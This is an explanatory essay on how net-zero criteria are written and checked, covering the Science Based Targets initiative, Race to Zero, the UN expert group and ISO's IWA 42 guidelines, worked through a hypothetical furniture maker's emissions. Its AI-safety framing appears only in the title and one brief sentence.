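# Moving net-zero criteria from private initiatives into ISO standards, and what it suggests for AI safety commitments

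## What a net-zero claim has to specify, and who can write the criteria

Net zero is the state in which greenhouse gas emissions have fallen as close to zero as possible and removals from the atmosphere balance the remainder. The idea comes from the 2015 Paris Agreement, in which governments called for a balance between sources and sinks of emissions across the whole planet. Companies, cities and universities then adopted it as a pledge about their own emissions. A company reaches organizational net zero when it has cut its emissions to a residual level and balances the rest with carbon dioxide removals.

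A net-zero promise needs criteria, or rules about what the company has to do and when it may claim to have done it. For a decade private bodies have written these criteria, above all the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which sets rules for corporate climate targets and checks companies against them. Since 2022 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the worldwide federation of national standards bodies, has been writing its own. Developers of advanced AI now also publish voluntary promises about which model capabilities will trigger which safeguards. They face a similar question about who should write the rules, but the net-zero case is older and better documented.

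### What one company leaves open

A hypothetical furniture maker announces that it will be "net zero by 2050". It emits 200,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year (the unit that puts all greenhouse gases on one scale). Carbon accountants call emissions from an organization's own sources Scope 1, those from the energy it buys Scope 2, and those from the rest of its value chain Scope 3. The furniture maker's boilers and vans emit 10,000 tonnes (Scope 1), and the power stations behind its electricity emit another 15,000 (Scope 2). The remaining 175,000 tonnes come from sawmills, foam and steel plants, hired hauliers and the disposal of old sofas (Scope 3).

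If the pledge covers only Scopes 1 and 2, the company can meet it without cutting the other 87.5% of its emissions. My proportions would be wrong for a cement works, but ISO notes in its 2026 guidance on a draft net-zero standard that Scope 3 is the largest part of many organizations' reported emissions. They also know least about this part because suppliers and customers hold the data, so criteria tend to make some allowance for it. In the *Interpretation Guide* (2022), part of the rulebook for the UN-backed Race to Zero campaign, reviewers asked for targets covering 90% of emissions on average, including Scope 3 where it is material and the data suffice.

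A target date doesn't specify how quickly emissions must fall before then. Suppose the furniture maker plans to reduce its emissions to 20,000 tonnes a year by 2050. If they fall in a straight line from 2025, it emits 2.75 million tonnes over the period. If it halves them by 2030 and then reduces them steadily, it emits 1.95 million. If it does nothing until 2045 and then makes the whole cut in five years, it still meets the target but emits 4.55 million, more than twice as much as with the early cut. Cumulative emissions determine how far the temperature rises, so the effect on the climate depends mostly on these totals. Criteria therefore prescribe a pathway and interim targets.

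The 20,000 tonnes were also an assumption. Residual emissions are those that remain at the net-zero date after all technically and economically feasible cuts, and "economically feasible" can be interpreted loosely. A company that declares 80,000 tonnes infeasible to cut has less to cut than one that allows itself 20,000, though it will later have to pay for more removals every year. In 2022 the reviewers at Race to Zero asked each network in the campaign to explain and justify its own definition instead of imposing a single one.

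The furniture maker could claim carbon neutrality much sooner by buying 200,000 carbon credits this year, without changing anything at its factory. A carbon credit is a tradable certificate for one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent that a project has reduced, avoided or removed. ISO lets an organization use credits to reach carbon neutrality while it goes on emitting. For net zero, a company may buy credits for removals to balance its residual emissions, but it may not buy credits in place of cuts. (Climate scientists use the terms differently. In the glossary of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's scientific panel, carbon neutrality means net-zero carbon dioxide.) Removals also vary in quality. Race to Zero asks for like-for-like removals, which means balancing fossil carbon with permanent storage rather than with, for example, a planted forest that can burn.

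Someone then has to check the claim. Validation checks that the assumptions behind a statement about the future, such as a target, are reasonable, while verification checks that a statement about the past, such as an emissions inventory, is materially correct. A verifier can check the furniture maker's fuel bills from last year, but a validator can only ask whether its plans for 2045 rest on reasonable assumptions. The plans might, for example, assume a supply of zero-carbon steel that no one expects to exist.

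It also matters who does the checking. In a first-party assessment the organization assesses itself, in a second-party assessment someone with an interest in it does, such as a customer, and in a third-party assessment an independent body does. The word "verified" doesn't distinguish these, so a figure checked by the company's own finance department may technically be verified.

### Four jobs

Talk about "standards" tends to run together four jobs that different bodies can do:

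- writing the criteria;
- assessing a company against them;
- accrediting the assessor, which means formally recognising that it is competent and impartial;
- making the criteria compulsory.

One organization can hold several of these roles. SBTi, for example, both writes criteria and validates companies' targets. ISO only writes standards. Assessors check compliance, national accreditation organizations recognize the assessors, and compliance is voluntary unless a government or a large customer requires it.

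Under ISO's neutrality principle, an International Standard may not mandate a specific form of validation or verification. The draft net-zero standard therefore requires companies to have their claims validated and verified but lets them choose a first-, second- or third-party check. ISO adds that outsiders are more likely to believe a claim that an accredited third party has checked, and that policymakers may cite the standard in a law that requires such a check.

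If companies switched from SBTi's criteria to ISO's, the only certain change would be who writes the criteria. Companies would still need an assessor and someone to vouch for the assessor, and nobody would be any more obliged to comply than before.

### How ISO makes a standard

ISO had 177 members in May 2026. Each member is the only standards body representing its country and has one vote, so Luxembourg's vote counts as much as China's. The national body brings together people from industry, government, universities and civil society in a committee, which works out a national position and nominates experts to the international working groups. Companies take part through these committees but do not vote at ISO.

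Technical committees, one for each field, draft ISO's standards. A country that commits to active work in a committee is a participating member (P-member), and one that only follows the work is an observer (O-member). Outside organizations can join as liaisons, which can comment and, in some categories, help draft, but cannot vote. Several of the other bodies that write climate standards take part in ISO's net-zero working group as liaisons.

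The procedure stands in the Directives that ISO/IEC (2026) issue jointly, IEC being the International Electrotechnical Commission, ISO's counterpart for electrical technology. After an optional preliminary phase a project passes through these stages:

| Stage | Document | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | New work item proposal | Two-thirds of the P-members voting approve, and at least four or five of them (depending on the committee's size) commit experts |
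| Preparatory | Working draft | The experts in the working group reach consensus |
| Committee | Committee draft | National bodies comment for 8 to 16 weeks; the chair judges whether there is consensus |
| Enquiry | Draft International Standard (DIS) | All national bodies vote over 12 weeks, while the public can comment through them |
| Approval | Final draft | All national bodies vote over six weeks; technical changes are no longer possible |
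| Publication | International Standard | The ISO office publishes within six weeks |

ISO/IEC define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, in which no major interested group maintains "sustained opposition" on a point of substance. Opponents have a right to a hearing and can appeal, but they have no veto. The committee's leadership has considerable influence because it decides whether an objection amounts to sustained opposition and whether to proceed despite it.

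A DIS or final draft passes its ballot if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by P-members are in favour and no more than one-quarter of all votes cast are negative. ISO does not count abstentions or negative votes submitted without technical comments. According to ISO's account of its voting rules, the one-quarter limit includes votes from countries that took no part in developing the text.

Together, the two conditions require broad support among the countries that worked on a draft and limited opposition among all those that voted. Suppose 40 P-members vote and nobody else does. If 28 are in favour, the draft has 70% support, which satisfies the two-thirds rule, but it fails because the 12 negative votes are 30% of the total. If 30 countries from outside the committee also vote yes, the negative share falls to 17% and the draft passes. But if only 26 of the 40 P-members were in favour,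 the draft would fail however many outside countries voted yes, because 65% is short of two-thirds. Countries outside the committee can also defeat a draft that the committee supports.

A DIS that passes and needs no technical changes can go straight to publication. Otherwise the committee prepares a final draft, or puts a revised DIS to another vote, lasting eight weeks. If a DIS fails, the committee can revise it, return it to the previous stage, turn it into a lesser kind of document or drop it. The ISO office cancels a project that has not reached the approval stage within 36 months, though the deadline can be extended once, by up to a year.

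Waiting for an international standard gives a country a partly legal benefit. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade gives international standards a special status, and a WTO committee has set six principles for deciding which standards qualify, including transparency, openness, and impartiality and consensus. ISO and IEC have built their procedures around those principles. Their members may also adopt an ISO text as a national standard.

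An International Workshop Agreement (IWA) carries the ISO name but requires almost none of the process described above. Anyone can propose one to ISO's technical management board. If the board agrees, the organizers announce a workshop at least 90 days ahead, and any organization may register, whether or not its national body has appointed it. The organizers should seek a balance of interests, but the minimum for calling the result international is attendance from more than one country. The workshop's chair decides when the participants have reached consensus. ISO then publishes the text without a vote of national bodies or further review, unless someone appeals within eight weeks.

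An IWA can be published quickly, but ISO reviews it after three years and after six must convert it into another kind of document or withdraw it. Competing IWAs can cover the same subject. *ISO, Net Zero Guidelines*, an announcement from the Italian certification body CSQA, gives urgent market need as the reason the format exists. IWA 42, the net-zero guidelines that ISO launched in November 2022, carries the ISO label, but that does not mean countries voted for it. ISO must convert or withdraw it by late 2028.

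### A crowded field

Many net-zero criteria already existed by the time of IWA 42. CSQA describes the guidelines as a response to the confusion caused by competing concepts of net zero. Oxford Net Zero, a research programme at the University of Oxford, first mapped the field in 2022. For the second edition (Oxford Net Zero, 2024), it compared 37 voluntary instruments in international use against almost 60 criteria.

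The Race to Zero campaign tried to impose some order on this. It began in 2020 under the High-Level Climate Champions, two envoys with a mandate from the member states of the UN climate convention, and it dealt with companies indirectly, through networks. Under its early rules, networks of companies, cities or universities wrote to the Champions to explain how their members' commitments met a "starting line", and the Champions decided which networks to admit. *Starting Line and Leadership Practices 3.0* (2022) assigns review of the networks, which the campaign calls partners, to an independent Expert Peer Review Group and makes the partners answerable for their members.

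The 2022 criteria have five headings. The head of the organization must *pledge* net zero by 2050 across all three scopes, with an interim target in the next decade that reflects a fair share of a 50% global cut by 2030. Within a year of joining, the organization must publish a *plan*. It must also *proceed* to immediate action, *publish* its progress at least annually, and *persuade*, which means bringing its lobbying and its trade associations into line with the goal. This last requirement is outside carbon accounting, so a company with an impeccable emissions inventory could still fail it.

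Most of these criteria apply to the criteria that partners set for their own members, and they leave the partners a lot of discretion. "Fair share" is the clearest case, since the Race to Zero reviewers accepted at least three readings of it. Some initiatives require every member to cut by half or more by 2030, while SBTi derives a company's target from a sectoral pathway and its share of the market. C40, a network of large cities, gives cities in the global South slower paths than cities in the North. The furniture maker might face quite different demands for 2030 depending on which network it joined, but it would be in the Race to Zero in each case.

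Oxford Net Zero's *Race to Zero Criteria Consultations* lists "upward convergence" as an aim, meaning that the criteria should pull everyone towards the best existing practice and then advance further. The campaign reached version 3.0 of its criteria in about two years, less time than ISO allows for a single standard. In *The Race to Zero strengthens and clarifies campaign criteria*, Oxford Net Zero's announcement of the campaign's reforms, the University of North Carolina public policy researcher Angel Hsu remarked that any company can claim to be going net zero by 2050, and that joining the campaign was a clear stamp of credibility on such a claim. Membership gave less assurance than her remark suggests, because the peer reviewers assessed partners, and whether anyone had examined a given company closely depended on the partner. As of June 2022, Race to Zero was still developing a mechanism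 for removing members who persistently failed to comply.

Offset labels, which let companies advertise themselves or their products as carbon neutral on the basis of carbon credits, had even less developed rules than the campaign and SBTi. The Integrity Council for the Voluntary Carbon Market had begun to define what counts as a good credit, and the Voluntary Carbon Markets Integrity Initiative had begun to define what a buyer may claim, but in late 2022 there was no complete system for either.

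### What the UN expert group asked for

On 31 March 2022, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up a High-Level Expert Group to develop stronger and clearer standards for the net-zero pledges of businesses, investors, cities and regions. The group was meant to address a "surplus of confusion and deficit of credibility", according to *Experts Issue Guide to Prevent Net-Zero Greenwashing by Non-State Actors*, a news report from the International Institute for Sustainable Development. Catherine McKenna, a former Canadian environment minister, chaired the group's 17 members, who included a former governor of China's central bank, a board member of the insurer Allianz and a climate campaigner. After seven months and consultations with more than 500 organizations, the group published *Integrity Matters* (2022) at the COP27 climate conference that November. The members endorsed the report's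 general thrust but did not claim to agree on every point.

The UN High-Level Expert Group's criteria closed most of the gaps in the furniture maker's pledge. Targets must cover the full value chain, with a first target for 2025 and new ones at least every five years. Companies may buy high-integrity credits on top of their own cuts, but cannot count them towards interim reductions. A company building or investing in new fossil fuel supply cannot claim to be net zero. The group also separated two claims that companies had blurred. A company is "net zero aligned" once it has sound targets that a third party has checked, reports on all its emissions and is meeting its interim targets. It has "achieved" net zero only when it has reached its long-term target and neutralised its remaining emissions with permanent removals.

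The group was less careful about separating the four jobs. It listed SBTi, ISO and the Partnership for Carbon Accounting Financials, which writes accounting methods for banks and investors, as examples of third parties that could check a company's targets. SBTi does validate targets, but ISO writes standards for others to apply and does not approve companies' targets.

The rules for assessing net-zero pledges were also unsettled in 2022. The group found that few voluntary initiatives had a clear way to remove members who broke their commitments, and that no international system existed for verifying pledges. It asked the bodies running these initiatives to check that members had reported all the relevant information, set a timeline for mandatory independent evaluation, handle complaints from the public, avoid conflicts of interest and expel members who would not comply. It also wanted the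 International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board to find out whether the existing rules for auditors were suitable for net-zero pledges.

Voluntary criteria, however good, bind only the companies that adopt them, and those companies may then lose business to competitors that don't. Two-thirds of the largest listed companies had no net-zero pledge, and only some of the remaining third had committed to an independent initiative. Most privately held and state-owned companies had no target. The group therefore called for regulation of pledges, transition plans (the documents that set out how an organization means to meet its targets) and disclosure, starting with the largest corporate emitters. It also proposed an international task force to keep national rules from diverging.

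It also described how the various bodies should work together. Voluntary initiatives such as SBTi experiment and raise ambition, and campaigns such as Race to Zero consolidate the best practice into general norms. ISO and the International Sustainability Standards Board, which writes disclosure standards, then draw on those norms to set ground rules for mass adoption, which makes it easier for governments to regulate.

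This division of labour is reasonable, but it assumes that a rule stays as strong when it moves from a small body of enthusiasts to a ballot that a quarter of the voting countries can block. ISO's neutrality principle also means it cannot require the independent verification that the UN High-Level Expert Group insisted on throughout, so a regulator would have to add that requirement.

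## The Science Based Targets initiative as a private standard-setter and validator

SBTi, which writes criteria and validates targets, cannot require any company to take part. Even so, companies, investors and civil society generally treat its net-zero standard as the benchmark for a credible commitment, according to *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard Version 2.0 published*, a briefing by the law firm Slaughter and May.

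### From a joint project to a charity

Four organizations set up SBTi in 2015: CDP, which collects environmental data from companies; the UN Global Compact, the UN's network for businesses; the World Resources Institute, a research organization; and WWF, a conservation group. The We Mean Business Coalition, an alliance of business climate groups, later became a partner. SBTi was a joint project of these organizations until 2023, when it became an independent company and charity.

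At that point, SBTi still both wrote the criteria and charged companies to be assessed against them. It then moved the assessments to a subsidiary, SBTi Services, which began work in 2024. SBTi's *Validation services* describes the subsidiary as a distinct legal entity that operates independently of the standard-setter. The separation is only partial, because SBTi, a charity, wholly owns the subsidiary and receives any profits it makes, according to SBTi Services' *Criteria Assessment Indicators* (2024).

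Applicants pay for validation. According to Froment's *SBTi explained* (2026), validating near-term and net-zero targets together cost £12,885 in September 2025 for a company with annual revenue below €1 billion, £16,731 for a larger one and £1,980 for a small or medium-sized enterprise. An older price list, SBTi's *SME Terms and Conditions*, gives a standard price of $14,500 and a price of $2,500 for small companies, with a waiver on request for companies based in developing countries. These sums are small for a multinational, and Froment, whose employer sells advice on the process, considers staff time, consultants and software the larger expense. The fee covers one assessment, whatever the result, so SBTi Services gains little by approving any particular target, but its total income depends on companies finding the criteria worth the effort.

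In July 2026 SBTi Services, which already sold validation, began selling an assessment of how ready a company is for the new version of the standard. *Readiness Assessment Service* (SBTi Services, 2026) sets the price at $500 or $4,200, depending on the company's size, and states that the result has no influence on validation. SBTi Services still has a conflict of interest, because it sells companies both preparation for validation and the validation itself.

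SBTi also depends on donations. Its main donors in the early 2020s were the IKEA Foundation and the Bezos Earth Fund, the climate fund of Amazon's founder. The Bezos Earth Fund's three-year, $18 million grant has since ended.

A standard takes effect only after a Technical Council of independent experts approves the text and the Board of Trustees, which is legally responsible for the charity, then adopts it. For the latest revision, these steps took place on 8 and 21 May, after two rounds of public consultation, according to SBTi's *Main Changes Document* (2026). Companies and governments have no vote, but companies can comment and take part in trials. More than 80 companies piloted the 2021 standard, according to BSR's *The New SBTi Standard Places Science at the Heart of Corporate Net-Zero Targets*, and 50 tested the 2026 revision, according to S&P Global (2026).

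### A validation, step by step

Suppose the furniture maker, with its 200,000 tonnes a year, applies under the 2021 Corporate Net-Zero Standard. After registering, it may announce a commitment, which SBTi's *Corporate Net Zero Standard How To flowchart* defines as a formal expression of intent to develop targets and submit them within 24 months. It then draws up an inventory of its emissions in a base year no earlier than 2015. Under SBTi (2024), the inventory may omit at most 5% of Scope 1 and 2 emissions combined and at most 5% of Scope 3 emissions.

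Near-term targets run for five to ten years from submission. Scope 1 and 2 emissions must fall at a pace consistent with limiting warming to 1.5°C. Scope 3 needs a near-term target only if it makes up at least 40% of total emissions. The furniture maker's share is 87.5%, so it needs one. That target must cover at least 67% of Scope 3 emissions, or 117,250 of the company's 175,000 tonnes, and the company chooses which emissions to include. These emissions can fall more slowly, at a pace consistent with keeping warming "well below 2°C".

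Under SBTi's usual method for absolute cuts, a company with a 2020 base year must reduce its Scope 1 and 2 emissions by 42% and its covered Scope 3 emissions by 25% by 2030. If the furniture maker's 200,000 tonnes were its 2020 emissions, the two cuts would come to about 39,800 tonnes, or 20% of the total. Race to Zero, which accepted SBTi's approach, starts from a global cut of 50% by 2030.

The furniture maker could promise that the suppliers behind its Scope 3 emissions will have science-based targets within five years, instead of committing to a numerical cut in those emissions. SBTi recommends that the suppliers get their targets validated but doesn't require it.

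The long-term targets run to 2050 at the latest, cover at least 90% of Scope 3 emissions and must match a 1.5°C pathway throughout. Most companies must therefore cut emissions by at least 90%, as BusinessGreen's *Net Zero Corporate Standard* reported when the standard appeared. SBTi thereby set a numerical limit on residual emissions, whereas Race to Zero had left each network to define them.

The 90% cut is less strict than it sounds because it applies only to the emissions the target covers. The furniture maker can cover 182,500 tonnes and cut them to 18,250. It does not have to cut the 17,500 tonnes of Scope 3 emissions it left out. Its total emissions then fall by 82%, and it must balance the remaining 35,750 tonnes with permanent removals every year. In SBTi's own worked example, the company leaves out much less, and 11.8% of its emissions remain.

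Carbon credits do not count as reductions towards either target. The furniture maker may use them to neutralize its residual emissions once it has met its long-term target. Before then, it may pay for climate projects in addition to making its own cuts.

After the company submits its targets, SBTi Services commits to deciding within 30 business days on near-term targets and within 60 on net-zero targets. Froment writes that the review usually begins three to four months after submission and that the whole process, including preparation, takes 7 to 15 months. The reviewers send the company technical queries. Approved targets appear on a public dashboard, and the company then reports its emissions every year and reviews its targets every five years.

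SBTi's reviewers check whether a company's targets meet the criteria, based on the emissions inventory the company supplies. They don't look at underlying records such as fuel bills, and the 2021 standard doesn't require an outside auditor to check the inventory.

### The dispute of April 2024

Many companies found their Scope 3 targets hard to meet because the cuts depended on suppliers they didn't control. Some wanted to count certificates bought elsewhere toward those targets. In autumn 2023 SBTi asked for evidence on "environmental attribute certificates", which include carbon credits and certificates for renewable electricity or low-carbon steel.

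On 9 April 2024, before SBTi had published any findings, its Board of Trustees announced that it had decided to extend the use of such certificates for Scope 3 beyond the existing limits. The board promised draft rules by July.

Within days, staff protested in a letter that the board had bypassed them and the initiative's procedure for changing a standard. They called for the statement to be withdrawn and for the chief executive, Luiz Amaral, and the trustees who had backed it to resign. On 12 April the trustees added a clarification that the standards had not changed and that any change would go through the normal procedure. On 2 July Amaral announced that he was leaving for personal reasons.

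At the end of July, SBTi published its review of the evidence on carbon credits. The submissions suggested that various types of credit did not deliver the emissions reductions they represented, and SBTi found clear risks in letting companies use them as offsets. The evidence came from people who chose to respond to a call for submissions, so it wasn't a representative sample. But the review gave little support for what the trustees had announced in April.

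SBTi had a procedure for this kind of decision, but the trustees announced the result in advance anyway, and no members could outvote them. The trustees retreated because SBTi's approval is worth little to a company if SBTi's own experts disown it. This can constrain a private body, but only if its staff are willing to risk their jobs by objecting publicly. In an ISO committee, the same proposal would have needed support from two-thirds of the participating countries that voted.

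Critics also pointed out that the Bezos Earth Fund supported a larger role for carbon credits. The board's agreement with a donor doesn't prove that the donor influenced it, but an organization with a few large donors will find that suspicion hard to dispel.

SBTi then took up the question of certificates in a revision of the whole standard. Its *Developing the Corporate Net-Zero Standard* gave the end of 2024 as the expected date for a consultation draft, which appeared in March 2025. The final text, published in June 2026, excluded carbon credits from progress towards targets but let companies use other certificates for Scope 3 under some conditions. The trustees thus got part of what they had announced two years earlier, through the normal process.

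### Version 2.0

SBTi published Version 2.0 on 11 June 2026. SBTi's *The Corporate Net-Zero Standard V2.0 Is Here* gives 1 February 2027 as the first day on which companies can use it for validation. They may choose the older criteria until 31 January 2028, according to SBTi's *The Corporate Net-Zero Standard*. (The summary inside the new standard gives the end of 2027 instead.)

The new standard, SBTi (2026), divides companies into two categories. Category A includes any company with a turnover of at least €450 million or at least 1,000 employees. In high-income countries it also includes medium-sized companies, including any with Scope 1 and 2 emissions of 10,000 tonnes or more. All other companies are in Category B. The furniture maker, with its 25,000 tonnes, would be in Category A if its parent company were German. If the parent were Indian, with 600 employees and a turnover of €200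 million, the furniture maker would be in Category B and would not need a Scope 3 target, so its required targets would cover one-eighth of its emissions.

Near-term targets now run for five years and start from the most recent data. Companies set separate targets for Scope 1 and Scope 2, which they could previously combine, and each target must cover all emissions in its scope. For Scope 1, a company can cut emissions in a straight line to their residual level by 2050, follow a pathway for its sector, or adopt a schedule for replacing its boilers and other equipment.

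The old 67% rule for Scope 3 no longer applies. A Category A company must instead cover every Scope 3 category that makes up at least 5% of the total, except those on a list of permitted exclusions where it has little influence. It can promise to cut emissions, to buy a rising share of lower-carbon materials, or to buy from suppliers that are making the transition. Long-term Scope 3 targets and the overall net-zero target are optional.

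Companies pursue their targets on a "best efforts" basis, which SBTi defines as taking all necessary and appropriate actions within their control or influence. A company that misses a target can stay in the scheme if it shows that it used the means available and tried to overcome barriers. Its next target then starts from its actual emissions, so it must cut emissions faster to reach the same level by 2050.

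The steeper path after a missed target doesn't make up for the excess emissions. Suppose the furniture maker's Scope 3 emissions are 175,000 tonnes in 2030 and must fall in a straight line to 10% of that by 2050, a cut of 7,875 tonnes a year. If it cuts nothing in the first five years, the required annual cut rises to 10,500 tonnes, but the company is still allowed to emit 122,500 tonnes in 2040, compared with 96,250 on the original path. SBTi recommends that companies buy removals after a miss but does not require it. It also intends to set minimum progress criteria, in a separate assurance manual, for companies that want new targets. Until those criteria exist, nobody can say how large a miss would disqualify a company.

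Under SBTi's implementation hierarchy, companies must try to cut emissions at the source before using less direct measures. The furniture maker would first have to consider using less steel in its springs or buying from a cleaner mill. If it cannot trace the steel to a particular mill, it may act within the shared supply system the steel comes from, which SBTi calls an activity pool. For example, it could buy certificates from a low-carbon mill in that system, separately from the physical steel. If that is also impossible, it may support low-carbon steel elsewhere in the sector, but only after documenting a structural obstacle, such as a technology that isn't yet on sale at scale, and high cost alone doesn't count as one.

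Such certificates can help a company meet a near-term target, but the company must report them separately from its physical inventory. It can claim an emissions reduction only if that inventory falls. For progress made through certificates, it may say that it has contributed to decarbonizing the system.

**Responsibility for ongoing emissions.** A company also emits on its way to net zero, and a voluntary programme recognizes those that pay for climate action elsewhere in the meantime. The programme has three levels:

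| Level | Emissions to cover | Payment | For the furniture maker, each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engaged | 1% of the total | No set price | 2,000 tonnes |
| Advanced | All of Scopes 1 and 2, and at least 10% of the total | $20 a tonne, or an equal volume of verified reductions or removals | 25,000 tonnes, $500,000 at the set price |
| Leadership (Category A) | 100% | $80 a tonne, including an equal volume of verified reductions or removals | 200,000 tonnes, $16 million |

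The lowest level costs very little, but the highest, Leadership, is so expensive that few companies are likely to seek it. Trellis, a trade publication, estimated that it would cost some heavy emitters billions of dollars a year. From 2035, SBTi plans to require Category A companies to support removals, starting at 1% of their emissions and rising to 100% by their net-zero year. But it describes this requirement as illustrative and will review it in Version 3.

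Version 2.0 has clearly stricter assurance requirements than the 2021 standard. Category A companies must have an independent third party check their base-year data to at least limited assurance, meaning the checker reports only whether it found anything that suggests a material error. At the end of the five-year period, a third party checks the company's account of its progress, and a validation body recognized by SBTi assesses that account against the standard. Under the 2021 standard, companies published their own progress reports, and SBTi did not assess them against the standard.

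Every company must also have a transition plan approved by its board. The validator confirms that the plan exists and contains the required elements, but does not judge its quality.

### The argument about flexibility

NewClimate Institute's *The SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard v2.0* (2026) makes the most detailed case against the new options. NewClimate, a German think tank that has often criticized corporate climate pledges, warns that similar companies in the same sector may set quite different Scope 3 targets, which outsiders would struggle to compare. For example, if one furniture maker promised a 25% cut in emissions and its competitor promised a 40% share of suppliers in transition, no one could tell from the targets which would do more for the climate. NewClimate also expects this flexibility to affect the consistency and integrity of validations, because validators have to judge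 more of these choices case by case.

For a maker of gas boilers, emissions from products in use are far larger than those from the factory. SBTi's standard lets a company ask to leave emissions from products in use out of its near-term targets if it can show that none of the ordinary target options reasonably applies. The company must then set a long-term target for these emissions, publish a plan with milestones and report on them annually. SBTi describes the exception as tightly constrained, but it had not yet written the procedure for granting exceptions when it published the standard.

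The objection that the net-zero target is optional is weaker, because companies could already set only near-term targets under SBTi's separate near-term criteria. The Corporate Net-Zero Standard, despite its name, now covers companies with no net-zero target.

Some requirements also became weaker during drafting. In May 2026 Froment told companies to expect a six-month deadline for submitting a transition plan, based on the draft then available. The final text gives Category A companies 15 months to publish theirs. Slaughter and May points out that the criteria also refer to "eligible net-zero pathways" where the 2021 text named 1.5°C.

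In its defence, SBTi argues that a company that expects to be thrown out for missing a target will choose one it is sure to meet or stay away altogether. In Business Chief's *SBTi Launches New Corporate Net Zero Standard*, a spokesperson denies that flexibility lowers the bar and says that it gives companies guidelines for claiming progress credibly. Francesco Starace, who chairs the trustees, writes in the foreword to the standard that companies had set targets in good faith and then found that technologies were not available at scale and that there were suppliers they couldn't control. Lawyers who advise companies have taken a similar view, and Beveridge & Diamond's *SBTi Corporate Net-Zero Standard 2.0* calls the new approach more pragmatic.

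The argument about incentives is sound within limits. Under the 2021 standard, a company had to meet requirements at the start but then do little more than report annually, so it could miss its targets without anyone examining why. A standard that allows for honest failure but requires a review of it may well produce more reductions than one with no review. NewClimate Institute itself credits the revision with stronger requirements on transparency and integrity. But the defence holds only if the review is serious, which depends on the minimum progress criteria that SBTi has yet to publish.

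### Uptake

SBTi counts more than 11,000 companies with validated targets. The count excludes companies that have only made a commitment, which requires no inventory or assessment. In March 2024, SBTi marked the net-zero commitments of more than 200 companies, including Microsoft, Unilever and Walmart, as removed because the companies had missed the 24-month deadline.

A validated target is not necessarily a net-zero target, either. According to Froment, more than 10,000 companies had validated targets in January 2026, 40% more than a year earlier, but only some 2,300 of them had a validated net-zero target. For the other three-quarters, SBTi had validated only promises to cut emissions over the next five to ten years.

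Froment also cites SBTi's figure that companies with science-based targets account for 40% of the world's stock-market value. Their share of emissions may not match, because SBTi does not currently validate targets for companies involved in extracting fossil fuels or, with a few exceptions, for those that refine or distribute them.

### Whether validated companies cut their emissions

*A beginner's guide to target validation* (Cochrane, 2026), by a manager at SBTi Services, lists benefits that companies report from setting targets, such as better relations with investors and faster decarbonization. These are the companies' own opinions, collected by SBTi. Peer-reviewed research on actual emissions is less favorable.

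*Science-Based Targets: On Target?* (Giesekam et al., 2021) used public reports from 81 early adopters to compare their progress with their targets. Most of the targets were on track or met, though just under half of the companies were behind on at least one. Progress was slower on Scope 3 than on Scopes 1 and 2. The study cannot show whether the targets caused the cuts, because it had no comparison group and companies that already expect their emissions to fall have the most reason to seek validation.

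Some of the reported progress also came from accounting. The operator of a wind farm can sell a renewable-energy certificate separately from the electricity, and under the usual accounting rules the buyer may then report its own electricity use as emission-free. The purchase seldom leads anyone to build another wind farm. The furniture maker could buy certificates for all its electricity and report Scope 2 emissions of zero instead of 15,000 tonnes. Its reported Scope 1 and 2 emissions would then fall by a combined 60%, beating a 42% target without any change to its boilers or vans.

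*Renewable energy certificates threaten the integrity of corporate science-based targets* (Bjørn et al., 2022) recalculated the Scope 2 emissions of 115 companies with science-based targets from 2015 to 2019, leaving out the reductions claimed through certificates. The companies' combined emissions as reported had fallen fast enough for the 1.5°C goal, but after the correction they only barely met the goal of well below 2°C. If companies kept using certificates at the same rate, 42% of the Scope 2 reductions they had promised would not happen. That projection assumes that certificates have no effect on how much renewable power gets built, which is probably close to the truth for cheap certificates from old plants and less so for long-term contracts with new ones.

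Version 2.0 deals with part of this problem. It sets separate targets for Scope 1 and Scope 2, so a company can no longer use electricity certificates to make up for emissions from a gas boiler. SBTi also now bases Scope 2 emissions targets on the grid that actually supplies the company. But a company may still choose to target a rising share of low-carbon electricity instead, and certificates count towards that share. The certificates must normally come from the same grid region and from a plant no more than 15 years old. The age limit excludes the oldest wind farms and dams, but not newer ones that would have been built anyway.

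## IWA 42, the 2022 ISO net-zero guidelines

IWA 42, ISO's first text on net zero, appeared about a year after SBTi's first Corporate Net-Zero Standard. It covers the same questions and takes some of its figures from SBTi, but it makes recommendations, whereas SBTi's standard sets criteria that a company's targets pass or fail.

### How ISO made it

On 4 November 2021, at the COP26 climate conference in Glasgow, the British Standards Institution (BSI), the UK's national standards body, announced a project called Our 2050 World together with ISO and Race to Zero. The project was meant to make net-zero targets, measurement and reporting clearer and more consistent, according to BSI's *COP26* (2021). The standards bodies of Canada, Kenya and Trinidad and Tobago were also founders, as a BSI contributor wrote on a Scottish Government website in *Work to internationally agreed Net-Zero Guiding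 Principles*. Race to Zero therefore helped set up the project that produced IWA 42, which built on Race to Zero's criteria.

IWA 42 took three months to create, ISO told the trade publication edie. ANSI's *Register for an International Workshop on Net-Zero Guiding Principles* (2022), a notice from the American national standards body, invited people in May to three online workshops. The 13 July workshop ran twice so that every region could attend. Participants approved the text in September, and ISO launched it on 11 November at COP27 in Sharm el-Sheikh.

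The UN High-Level Expert Group published its recommendations the week IWA 42 was launched, two months after the workshop had approved the guidelines, so ISO could align them with the group's objectives but not with its recommendations. For example, IWA 42 has no counterpart to the group's rule that a company building new fossil fuel supply cannot claim to be net zero.

Publicity for the guidelines usually credits them to 1,200 experts from over 100 countries. BSI's certification page uses that phrase, but its catalogue describes the 1,200 as "organizations and individuals registered to take part". By that description, the figure counts sign-ups, and the 100 countries are where the registrants came from. Anyone could register, from a large company to a single consultant, so the figure doesn't show how many had expertise, attended a session or endorsed the result. Participation was still wide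 for a few months' work. When Race to Zero revised its criteria earlier that year, it received a little over 200 comments, according to edie's *Race to Zero toughens up membership criteria* (2022).

### What it recommends

IWA 42, ISO's *Net Zero Guidelines* (2022), opens with definitions and ten guiding principles, including urgency, credibility, and equity and justice. Its recommendations are for any organization with emissions and for what ISO calls governance organizations, which set rules for others, such as governments, regulators and voluntary initiatives. ISO advises governance organizations to start with the largest emitters and to require annual third-party verification.

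Many of the provisions have a recognizable origin in private criteria:

| Point | Private criteria in 2022 | IWA 42 |
|---|---|---|
| End date | Race to Zero: 2050 at the latest | The same, but potentially well before 2050 for large organizations and those in developed countries |
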